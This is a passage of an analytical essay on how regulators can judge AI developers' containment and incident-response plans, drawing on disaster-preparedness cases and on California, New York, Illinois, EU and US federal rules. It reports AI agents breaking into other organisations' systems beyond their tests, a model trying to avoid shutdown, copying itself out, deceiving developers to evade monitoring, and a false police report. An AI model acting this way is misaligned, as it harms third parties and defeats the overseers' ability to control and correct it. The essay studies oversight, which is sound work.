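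Louisiana also learned from a failure. When people fled Hurricane Ivan in September 2004, some drivers needed ten hours or more for a trip that normally takes less than two. Louisiana and Mississippi then redesigned their scheme for opening inbound motorway lanes to outbound traffic and gave residents maps of the new routes. Louisiana's plan for people with cars worked well before Katrina, when about a million people drove out of the region within two days and traffic moved much better than it had for Ivan. The state's plan for people without cars failed that same week.

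The World Trade Center in New York allows a similar comparison. After a bomb exploded beneath it in 1993, many people took hours to get down dark and smoky stairs. The owners installed emergency lighting and glowing markings, and held regular fire drills. On 11 September 2001, about 99% of the people below the floors the planes hit got out alive. Preparation was only part of the reason, since the towers were less than half full that morning. Government investigators estimated that roughly 14,000 people might have died if both towers had been full.

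Luck can always affect the outcome of single events like these, but emergencies in childbirth are common enough to count. At Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, all maternity staff began rehearsing what to do when a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. Tim Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that 9.3% of these babies were injured before the training (30 of 324) and 2.3% afterwards (6 of 262), although the emergency was as common as before. When a later trial introduced similar training at 12 maternity units in Scotland in a random order, the condition of newborn babies did not clearly improve. The trial had the stronger design, but it measured a broader outcome, and some units may have trained less thoroughly than Southmead. Rehearsal can probably improve a response, but a regulator cannot assume that every training programme does.

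The evidence closest to AI comes from computer security. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2022 reports that breaches cost an average of $3.26 million at companies that had a response team and regularly tested their plan, compared with $5.92 million at companies that did neither. Well-run companies may both test their plans and lose less for other reasons, and IBM sells help with incident response, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

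None of these results isolates the effect of a written plan, because in every case people had also rehearsed or built something, often after learning from an earlier failure exactly what was wrong. A regulator therefore has more reason to trust a developer that has corrected a known fault than one whose plan merely looks complete.

### What a reader could detect in an AI developer's plan

Some of these responses failed because planners had prepared for the wrong scenario, some because nobody had provided what the plan required, and some because staff had never practised it. Alyeska's response had at least the first two problems. Each problem shows up differently in a document.

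A wrong scenario is the problem a reader is most likely to spot, because planners often write down their assumptions. Anybody could have asked Alyeska what it would do in a storm. A reader of an AI developer's plan could ask what happens if the monitoring misses the first hour, if the agent has already copied itself, or if the tools responders need are on the same network as the agent. OpenAI's safety case for the run of 20 September included the assumption that its model could not reach the live internet, which a sceptical reviewer could have challenged. The same reviewer would probably not have foreseen that AI models would refuse to help Hugging Face.

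Clarke's criteria are also useful for judging AI developers' plans, although developers will find them hard to meet. No company has experience of stopping a capable model that is trying to avoid shutdown, so any confident account of how to do it deserves suspicion. A developer could avoid writing a fantasy document by saying which parts of its plan have worked before and which are guesses. A regulator should not mark the developer down for admitting this. If it does, the next developer will leave its guesses unlabelled.

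A lack of resources is harder to detect from a written plan. If a developer states how many investigators it has on call and how many agents each can handle, a reader can compare their total capacity with the number of agents it runs. A similar comparison would have exposed the shortage of chemicals in Alaska. Discovering that the barge was empty would have required an inspection, because its load changed from week to week.

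Other resources may exist but be promised to several organizations. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that several nursing homes had booked the same ambulance companies, which could not serve them all at once. Every contract may have been genuine, and a reviewer who read only one home's plan would have seen nothing wrong. AI developers might rely on the same outside security firm or small government team, and a regulator could discover this only by comparing their plans.

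A document reveals least about how well a developer has practiced its response. A developer that lists no drills has probably held few, but a list of dates doesn't show whether anyone learned from them. The list is more informative if the developer also records what went wrong and what it changed. For example, it might record that it lowered an alarm limit in April because a drill in March showed that the alarm came too late. A developer could invent such a record, but it would also have to invent the supporting logs.

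Talking to the staff is a quick additional check. All 20 administrators in the first nursing home study thought their plans were good enough, and nine said their plans ensured adequate food, water and medicine even though those plans included no such provisions. A regulator could phone the leader of a developer's night team and ask who is allowed to shut down the main model, how to do it and whom to call next. Comparing the answers with the plan would take five minutes.

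## When comparison informs and when it misleads

A regulator who read the nursing homes' plans side by side could have noticed that several had booked the same ambulance companies. But comparing the homes could also have misled the regulator. A home on a hill rarely has to evacuate in a hurricane, so ranking homes by how seldom they moved their residents would have rewarded some for their location.

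Comparisons of AI developers can also mislead. Developers may work in different circumstances, or all have the same weakness. A score may reflect how much a company publishes, and a standard based on what companies do will fall if they all do less.

### Are AI developers as different as nuclear sites?

Carr refused to compare nuclear plants' emergency plans because landscape, weather and population varied too much between sites. His argument is weaker for AI developers, which train similar models by similar methods and give them similar tools.

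AI developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other companies during tests, and Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that Meta's systems did much the same. If three developers wrongly believed that their tests were isolated, a regulator can reasonably ask every developer how it now checks that its tests are isolated, and compare the answers.

Some differences do matter because they limit which answers a regulator can compare. DeepSeek and Mistral let anyone download many of their models, so they cannot switch off the copies that other people run. OpenAI had hundreds of agents working at once in the July attack, while a smaller developer might never run more than twenty. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent cases would suffer more from a sudden shutdown than a firm that uses one to write advertisements, so their suppliers need different arrangements.

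| Question about the plan | Developers a regulator can fairly compare |
|---|---|
| Who may order a shutdown at night? | All of them |
| How long does it take to stop an internal test after an alert? | Those that run similar numbers of agents with similar access |
| How quickly could the developer withdraw a released model? | Those that keep control of their released models |
| How would essential customers manage without the model? | Those with similar customers |

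But a difference in circumstances is not always an excuse. The planners at Seabrook could not change where the beach was, and the NRC had separate rules for judging the site. AI developers choose most of their circumstances, including whether to let people download a model and how many agents to run, and few rules restrict those choices. If a regulator excused a developer from comparison because nobody could recall its model, the regulator would be rewarding the decision that made the emergency harder to manage. It would do better to ask for more protection before release, such as longer testing.

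A regulator can also remove some of the differences by giving every developer the same problem. The Federal Reserve does this with large banks when it estimates what each would lose in the same hypothetical recession. An AI regulator could ask each developer what it would do if 500 agents with internet access began attacking another company at 3 am. The regulator would have to change the scenario regularly, or developers would prepare for that attack and neglect others.

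### Five oil companies with one plan

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and oil began pouring into the Gulf of Mexico from a BP well. The oil was still flowing on 15 June, when members of Congress questioned the heads of BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell about their plans for such a spill. The transcript is in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010).

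The committee had compared the five plans, each more than 500 pages long. Ed Markey, who chaired the hearing, said they were 90% identical. The same contractor, The Response Group, had written all five. Four of the companies planned to protect walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for three million years, and three gave a telephone number for the same scientist, who had died in 2005. BP and ExxonMobil said in identical wording that if the usual controls failed to stop a blowout on the sea floor, they would activate the plan and assemble a team of technical experts.

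Ranking these plans by the size of spill each company claimed it could handle would have misled a regulator. BP claimed 250,000 barrels a day, Chevron and Shell each claimed more than 200,000, and ExxonMobil claimed more than 150,000, so BP would have ranked first. By the time of the hearing, BP's well was releasing perhaps 40,000 barrels a day, and the company was capturing about 15,000.

The comparison was still informative because it exposed the copying. A biologist who read only one plan could have spotted the walruses, but would probably have taken them for one company's mistake. Finding them in four plans made it hard to believe that anybody at those companies had read the plans carefully. The committee also found that all five companies relied on the same spill contractor and the same 22,000 gallons of chemical dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi, far less than the roughly 1.8 million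 gallons that responders eventually used.

Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, called the walruses an embarrassment but defended the similarity between the plans. He said regulations prescribed much of what a plan had to contain, including the models that companies used to project a spill. He also told the hearing that nobody should be surprised to find the plans alike, according to Oil Watchdog (2010), a campaign group's blog. He had a point, because big spills are rare enough that five separate clean-up fleets would be wasteful, and it would be better for all five companies to use the same good plan than for each to write its own bad one.

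METR (2025) found that twelve AI companies' safety policies had many of the same components, which may mean only that the companies had learned from one another. To distinguish learning from thoughtless copying, a regulator should look at the parts that ought to differ, such as names, phone numbers, tools and the number of agents. If two developers with very different computer systems describe the same shutdown procedure word for word, at least one of them has probably not tried it.

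ExxonMobil's plan did differ from the others in one part. It had a 40-page appendix on dealing with the press, with 13 press releases already drafted, but only nine pages on removing oil. Page counts are a crude measure, since a company could describe a good clean-up procedure in nine pages, but they gave Congress a reason to ask about ExxonMobil's priorities.

Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, concluded that none of the five plans was adequate. He could say this with some confidence because BP had just tried to carry out its own and failed. Before April, comparing the plans could have shown that the companies would all respond in the same way, but not that the response would fail. Because the plans were similar, BP's failure was strong evidence that the other four would fail too. An AI regulator can reason in the same way. When one developer's automatic stop does not work, every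 developer with a similar mechanism should have to test its own.

Ten days after the hearing, Markey introduced a bill to make the companies update their plans, according to his office's *Markey Bill to Force Oil Companies to Relocate Walruses* (2010). In July, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced they would spend $1 billion on a shared system for capturing oil from a deep-water blowout. The spill was probably the main reason, though the hearing had made it harder for the four to present BP as an exception.

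A ranking can also hide a weakness that every company has. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave no company a grade above D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that might become more capable than people. In July 2026, Anthropic led that part of the index with a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

### Scores that depend on what companies publish

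In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in frontier AI, scored five developers on six practices, with scores of up to 5. One practice was publishing a containment plan, which sets out what staff will do if a model tries to escape human control, including whose access they will revoke and when they will shut the model down. The table shows these scores beside the Future of Life Institute's July scores, in which an A is worth 4.

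| Developer | Future of Life Institute, overall | Guidelight, overall | Guidelight, published containment plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.50 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.50 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.50 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0.67 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.83 | 1 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the two sets of overall scores is about 0.87. The correlation between the institute's overall scores and Guidelight's scores for the containment plan is about 0.05.

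Five companies are too few to show that general safety scores are unrelated to developers' preparations for an incident. If Guidelight had assigned its overall scores to the five at random, they would have matched the institute's order at least as closely as the actual scores did about one time in 20. And if Anthropic had published a plan that earned a 3, the second correlation would have been 0.87, the same as the first, instead of 0.05.

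The gap in Anthropic's record is still a good reason to look at each practice separately. A regulator who saw that Anthropic ranked first in the institute's index and joint first in Guidelight's might have assumed it had published something about containment.

Guidelight used only public material, so a score of 0 does not mean that Anthropic or Meta has no plan. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian summary of a TechCrunch article, notes that a developer without public documents may still have internal measures. Inc. Russia reports that Google said the scores did not reflect all its safeguards, but that Google did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one.

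OpenAI's 3 is also hard to interpret, because the company got the highest mark for a containment plan partly as a result of having to explain a public containment failure. According to Assodigitale, OpenAI earned the score by pausing or stopping work after several security incidents and describing what it had to do before restarting, although Guidelight found no formal public plan for future incidents. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, linked the score to the Hugging Face attack, after which the company disclosed more about how it isolates misbehaving models.

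Disclosure bias occurs when a score meant to measure preparation partly measures how much a company publishes. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia, says that companies avoid publishing detailed containment policies partly because customers could sue them for misleading advertising if they didn't follow the details. A company with a precise internal plan and cautious lawyers might therefore publish two vague paragraphs and score lower than a company that has no internal plan but publishes a confident policy.

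These scores give a company no credit for an unpublished plan. That is fair for customers and journalists, who cannot check such a plan, but a regulator who can demand it does not need to guess from what the company chose to publish.

Letter grades add another source of error, because a tiny change in score can change the grade. OpenAI's overall grade from the Future of Life Institute fell from a C+ in December to a C in July because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Anthropic could have lost 0.36 points, twelve times as much, and kept its C+. Even if all seven experts had graded all six domains, lowering about four of those 42 grades by one step, such as from a B to a B-, would have been enough to produce OpenAI's drop. A newspaper could accurately report that OpenAI had been downgraded even if nothing important had changed at the company.

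### Commitments that depend on competitors

Developers attach different conditions to the clauses that let them relax their commitments when rivals do less. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Semafor reported that Anthropic, under its February 2026 policy, would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

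The companies' statements about slowing the whole industry are conditional too. In the months before the July index, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support for being able to slow or pause frontier development, but none offered to stop first. The institute pointed out that each wanted several well-funded companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, to stop at the same time on terms everybody could verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement.

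There is a good argument for conditional commitments when the danger is misuse. If a rival's model will already help anyone write a computer virus, a developer that blocks such requests mostly sends the attackers to the rival. The block then prevents less harm but still annoys legitimate users.

The argument does not work for incident response. Suppose Model D breaks into a hospital's computers and its developer takes four hours to stop it. The hospital suffers the same harm even if a competitor would have needed six hours to stop its own model, so the comparison does not excuse the delay. Each developer's response protects people mainly from that developer's own model, so a regulator could accept some competitor clauses for misuse safeguards and refuse them for shutdowns, notifications and repairs.

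A regulator's standard can fall in the same way if it is purely relative. Suppose five developers need 10, 15, 20, 30 and 60 minutes to stop a misbehaving agent, and the regulator requires everyone to be at least as fast as the median, 20 minutes. If all five then take twice as long, the requirement loosens to 40 minutes. Their ranking stays the same, so a regulator that looked only at the ranking would not notice the decline.

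It can prevent this by writing "20 minutes" into its rules in the first year and relaxing the limit only for a stated safety reason. This turns the comparison into an absolute standard. Twenty minutes may still be too slow, because it is only the middle figure among five developers who set their times for their own reasons, but they can no longer loosen the standard by all slowing down.

If AI developers know that the best response time will become the legal minimum standard, they have a reason to respond more slowly than they could. Soviet factory managers learned not to exceed their production targets by much, because planners would raise the next year's target to match. A regulator could reduce the problem with unannounced drills, in which staff who deliberately worked slowly would have to explain themselves immediately.

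### Did preparedness scores predict deaths from COVID-19?

Even a carefully made comparison may not predict what happens in an emergency. In October 2019, an American nonprofit, a university research centre and the research arm of The Economist's publisher released the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, weeks before COVID-19 appeared.

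The early results looked bad for the index. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their deaths per million people up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have slightly more deaths. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, an older exercise in which visiting experts and a country's own officials jointly score its preparations. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* reports that other researchers also found the index predicted responses poorly, both across all 195 countries and among the 38 mostly wealthy members of the OECD.

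The two health scores were closely correlated, at 0.82. Both sets of assessors had perhaps looked for similar things, and neither had found what kept deaths down in the first months. Similarly, the agreement between Guidelight and the Future of Life Institute suggests that they are measuring something consistently, but not that what they measure will matter in an emergency.

Later work was more favourable to the index. According to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, many countries had counted only a small share of their COVID-19 deaths, and global deaths were at least three times the reported number. The paper links better preparedness to fuller records, which made the better-prepared countries look worse in a comparison of reported deaths. Counts of AI incidents likewise make careful developers look worse, because those developers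 record more of their incidents.

*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number, which are harder for a government to miss. It attributed the strange early result largely to uncounted deaths, older populations and the virus's earlier arrival in high-scoring countries. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for under-reporting and age across countries and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. Some of the team had helped to produce the index, which is a reason for caution, but the corrections are sensible. Adjusting for age matters because COVID-19 killed old people far more often than young ones, and high-scoring countries have more old people.

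Whether the index appeared to work also depended on when it was checked. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, examined the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between score and death rate was 0.52, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-rated countries tended to have lower death rates, as the index's makers would have hoped.

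A correlation of −0.55 means that the scores account for about 30% of the variation in death rates among these countries. That makes them useful, but a country's death rate can still be far from what its score predicts. The United States had the highest score in the world but lost more than a million people. The same index ranked it 175th for access to health care, a serious weakness that its overall score didn't reflect.

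Researchers had data on up to 195 countries and millions of deaths, and still needed about three years to establish that the index was moderately informative. An AI regulator might have only twelve developers to compare, and with that few, a correlation of 0.55 would narrowly fail the usual statistical test for ruling out chance. So even if a developer's overall safety score does predict its response to a catastrophe, nobody is likely to show this soon.

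Smaller predictions are easier to check. A regulator could ask developers how often their night teams would recognise a dangerous alert, then compare the answers with the teams' results in rehearsals. If developers that predicted high rates did no better than the others, the regulator would know within months that it should stop relying on that question.

### When a comparison is worth making

The earlier comparison of six developers' shutdown times avoids several of these problems. The regulator asked everyone the same question about the same task, and the answers were in minutes. But it relied entirely on what the developers reported. Model D's developer calculated its four hours honestly, while the one that answered ten minutes may have been guessing, as BP presumably was with its 250,000 barrels. The regulator should visit both, because if it investigated only the slowest, companies would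 soon learn to give shorter answers.

The regulator should also ask why the times differ before treating the difference as a fault. Model D's developer might be waiting for users to complain while its rivals monitor their models directly, a problem it can fix. Or it might serve hospitals that need an hour to switch to another system. In that case, the regulator could compare it with other developers that serve hospitals, or ask why the developer had not arranged a backup that would let it act sooner.

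Suppose the visit confirms that the fastest developer can stop its model in ten minutes, and that it has similar systems and customers to Model D's developer. Comparison is strongest here, because that developer can no longer claim that a faster shutdown is impossible.

Comparison is much weaker as evidence that a plan is good enough. If all six developers had needed four hours, the regulator would have had to look at the models instead and work out how much damage one could do in that time.

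## What the judge is able to see, and who the judge is

A regulator has to test a model, or rely on somebody who has, to work out how much damage it could do in four hours. To find out whether the night team could stop it sooner, the regulator needs the unpublished plan, the drill results and the logs, all of which the developer holds.

OpenAI said in its response to the Future of Life Institute's survey that it has formal response plans and on-call staff. This may well be true, but a reader of the survey cannot check it. An official with the right to see the rota and telephone the person on duty could check most of it in an afternoon. The laws that now cover frontier AI developers give very few officials that right.

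### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than a hundred trillion trillion computing operations. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.

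The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. If Model D's developer had published its 3% limit on complaints and the limit had worked as described, the developer would have complied, however late the limit took effect. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that publishes no framework or breaks its own, but not from one that follows a poor framework.

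Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little. A developer that publishes a thirty-minute limit for shutdowns risks a fine if its staff take forty minutes, while a rival that promises to act "promptly" faces much less legal risk.

The law gives some force to claims like the one in OpenAI's survey answer, because it forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI repeated the claim today and it was false, the attorney general could sue, but would first have to find out. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no express power under the act to demand an internal plan or inspect a company. The best source may be the staff, because the law protects employees who handle the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious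 danger. That protection should cover much of a night team.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects. An official could use those words to reject a single vague paragraph on incidents, even if the same paragraph might pass in California.

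A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will read the incident reports. It will also evaluate large developers and report on them every year, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's power to make and enforce rules broad. The department might, for instance, write a rule that a detailed account of incident response must specify who can order a shutdown and how long one takes. It is less clear that the office could reject a detailed plan whose shutdown is too slow, because the statute requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework but not to reach any level of safety.

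Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must have a framework from 1 January 2028 and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work as intended.

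That is a real improvement, although a process can work as intended and still be a bad one. The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. An auditor could therefore report that Model D's night team leader was afraid to order a shutdown, but would probably have to record the 3% limit as compliant.

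The auditor, whom the developer hires, may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. State officials, including the one who decides whether to sue, are entitled to less. The developer sends them a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and if they ask for more, it can still withhold trade secrets and security details.

If officials don't enforce these acts, nobody else can. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under them. California leaves the penalties to its attorney general, though employees there can sue over retaliation.

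### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, not just describe how they do so. Developers can show they comply by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

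Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them, and goes ahead only if the model meets them. It gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it, followed by a report on each model. The public may see only summaries. The Code covers risk assessment before release and incident reporting afterwards at length, but has much less on what staff should do in the first hour of an incident.

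Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and, if those are not enough, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, whereas the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation.

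The Commission can thus judge adequacy, and it is the only one of the four regulators that clearly can. But the Act does not set an acceptable level of systemic risk, so the Commission's staff still need a way to decide whether the level a developer chooses is good enough. It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company has only used internally, as in the July attack, whereas the state laws explicitly cover internal use.

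So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Late in 2026 it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies. Comparing so many replies should help its staff notice what a particular company has left out. But the answers are the companies' own accounts, and the Commission would learn more by asking for the logs behind a few of them.

### How soon officials must hear

| Regime | Event | Deadline for the first report |
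|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the developer becomes aware |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
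| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery, to a suitable authority such as the police |

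All three states let a developer amend its first report, which weakens the Frontier Model Forum's warning that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. The definition of an incident matters more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days.

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, and no one has suggested damage on that scale. It would therefore count only under the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and so shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. OpenAI was testing its agents'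 hacking skills, not trying to make them deceive the company, so the exclusion probably would not apply. But OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed the meaning of several terms in the definition, and OpenAI would have been the first to interpret them.

The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI took weeks to notice that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and no deadline in the table would have started during that time. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore miss every incident without filing a late report. To catch such a developer, a regulator has to examine its monitoring.

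None of the state reporting duties requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model has entered, although that organisation needs the information most urgently. A legislature could add this requirement in one sentence.

### Washington's measures in 2026

On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for AI safety, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If the companies keep their word, outsiders will audit them more than a year before Illinois requires audits, but each company can decide how much its auditor sees.

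After Anthropic's false tip to the police, the White House's Super Intelligence Force ordered developers in October to report incidents to the federal government immediately. That is stricter than any deadline in the table. It suits a false murder report, which anyone can recognise as a mistake, better than an event like Model D's, whose cause staff misjudged for hours.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would go furthest. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that large developers would have to keep the technical ability to block users, cut a model's computing power, disable particular capabilities and shut the model down. The secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps in proportion to the danger. Grounds for an order would include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills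 at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. Officials could check compliance through audits and on-site inspections. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill would require an ability that inspectors could test, whereas the state laws mostly require a description. But the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. According to Anadolu Agency, it applies to companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from that system. OpenAI's agents ran partly on an unreleased experimental model, and whether such a model would count could depend on how officials grouped it with the company's products.

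Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Reason that such a law could create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would meet the standard and stop there when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. The warning is fair for any minimum standard, and the nuclear plans that complied without protecting people well are examples. But his warning depends on developers competing on safety now, and the fall in most companies' scores in the Future of Life Institute's July index suggests that this competition is weak.

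### Auditors whom the developer pays

Both Illinois and the White House accord rely on auditors. An auditor with access to a developer's records can answer questions that no public document settles. Suppose the night team mishandles one serious alert in ten. An auditor who picks 30 past alerts at random and reads the logs has about a 96% chance of finding at least one that the team mishandled. If the developer picks the 30, the auditor may find none.

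Some of the best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with repeat measurements by independent teams. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the independent teams found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

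For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements as a check. Later they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants began to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things together, it is unclear exactly how much each change contributed.

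Illinois has adopted only part of this. A developer may not make payment depend on the auditor's findings, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. Gujarat's auditors misreported readings that anyone with the right instrument could check. Whether a developer has "substantially complied" is much more a matter of opinion, so a lenient auditor would be harder to catch.

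The ban on financial interests may not cover consulting work either, since the act does not mention it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. In AI, there is also a shortage of outside experts, because few people outside the developers know how to assess a frontier model's safety, and some of them used to work for a developer. A state agency that assigned auditors and paid them from a fee on developers would remove the most obvious pressure on them. Illinois already charges developers for the cost of running its law, so it would not need a new kind of tax.

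### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor usually arrives after the event. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers let third-party evaluators work inside their companies. He committed Anthropic to it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working alongside the night team could see whether anyone recognised a real alert when it arrived and hear why nobody stopped the run. Wijk and colleagues examined only the week that OpenAI had chosen, whereas a permanent evaluator would have been there on 27 June, when staff decided that the test could continue.

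The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used resident inspectors since the late 1970s and keeps them at every nuclear plant. They have their own office on the site and the right to enter the control room. The commission pays them and normally moves them after at most seven years, so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff.

That can happen quickly, as it has in bank supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study what its supervisors had got wrong. In his 2009 report, he criticised their deference to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen this attitude develop within three weeks on the job. An evaluator who eats lunch every day with the people running the models, and perhaps hopes to work there, would also be tempted to defer to them.

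The terms of the arrangement therefore matter more than where the evaluator sits. If the developer can end the arrangement at will, choose which meetings the evaluator attends and decide what the evaluator may publish, the evaluator is closer to a consultant. NRC inspectors do not need a plant's permission to report what they have seen, and the plant cannot remove them.

### Government institutes with voluntary access

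The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with public money, so it doesn't need funding from developers, but it relies on them for access because no British law requires them to hand over a model. In 2024 Politico reported that several developers had promised to cooperate but had not given the institute the early access it expected. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

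A developer can still decide which version to provide and for how long, and an institute that publishes harsh findings may worry about getting access to the next model. The United States has gone a little further. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that allows the government to assess the most advanced systems for national security risks before release.

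These institutes mostly test models rather than companies. They are well placed to estimate how long an agent would need to copy itself elsewhere, but they learn much less about whether the developer's staff would stop it in that time. Public funding doesn't guarantee independence. Japan's nuclear regulator, for example, had its own reasons not to admit that the plans around Fukushima were inadequate.

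### Confidential or public?

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. An attacker who knew exactly what activity triggered an alert could stay just short of it. A model might do the same, because developers train models on text from the internet, which could include a published plan.

Secrecy also makes people more candid. American aviation regulators learned in the 1970s that pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names. INPO's inspectors get frank answers from nuclear plant staff for a similar reason. An AI engineer who has ignored an alert will probably be more honest about why to someone who won't publish the explanation.

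But a warning that stays inside one company can't help others. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. AI developers whose tests have similar faults need one another's warnings just as much.

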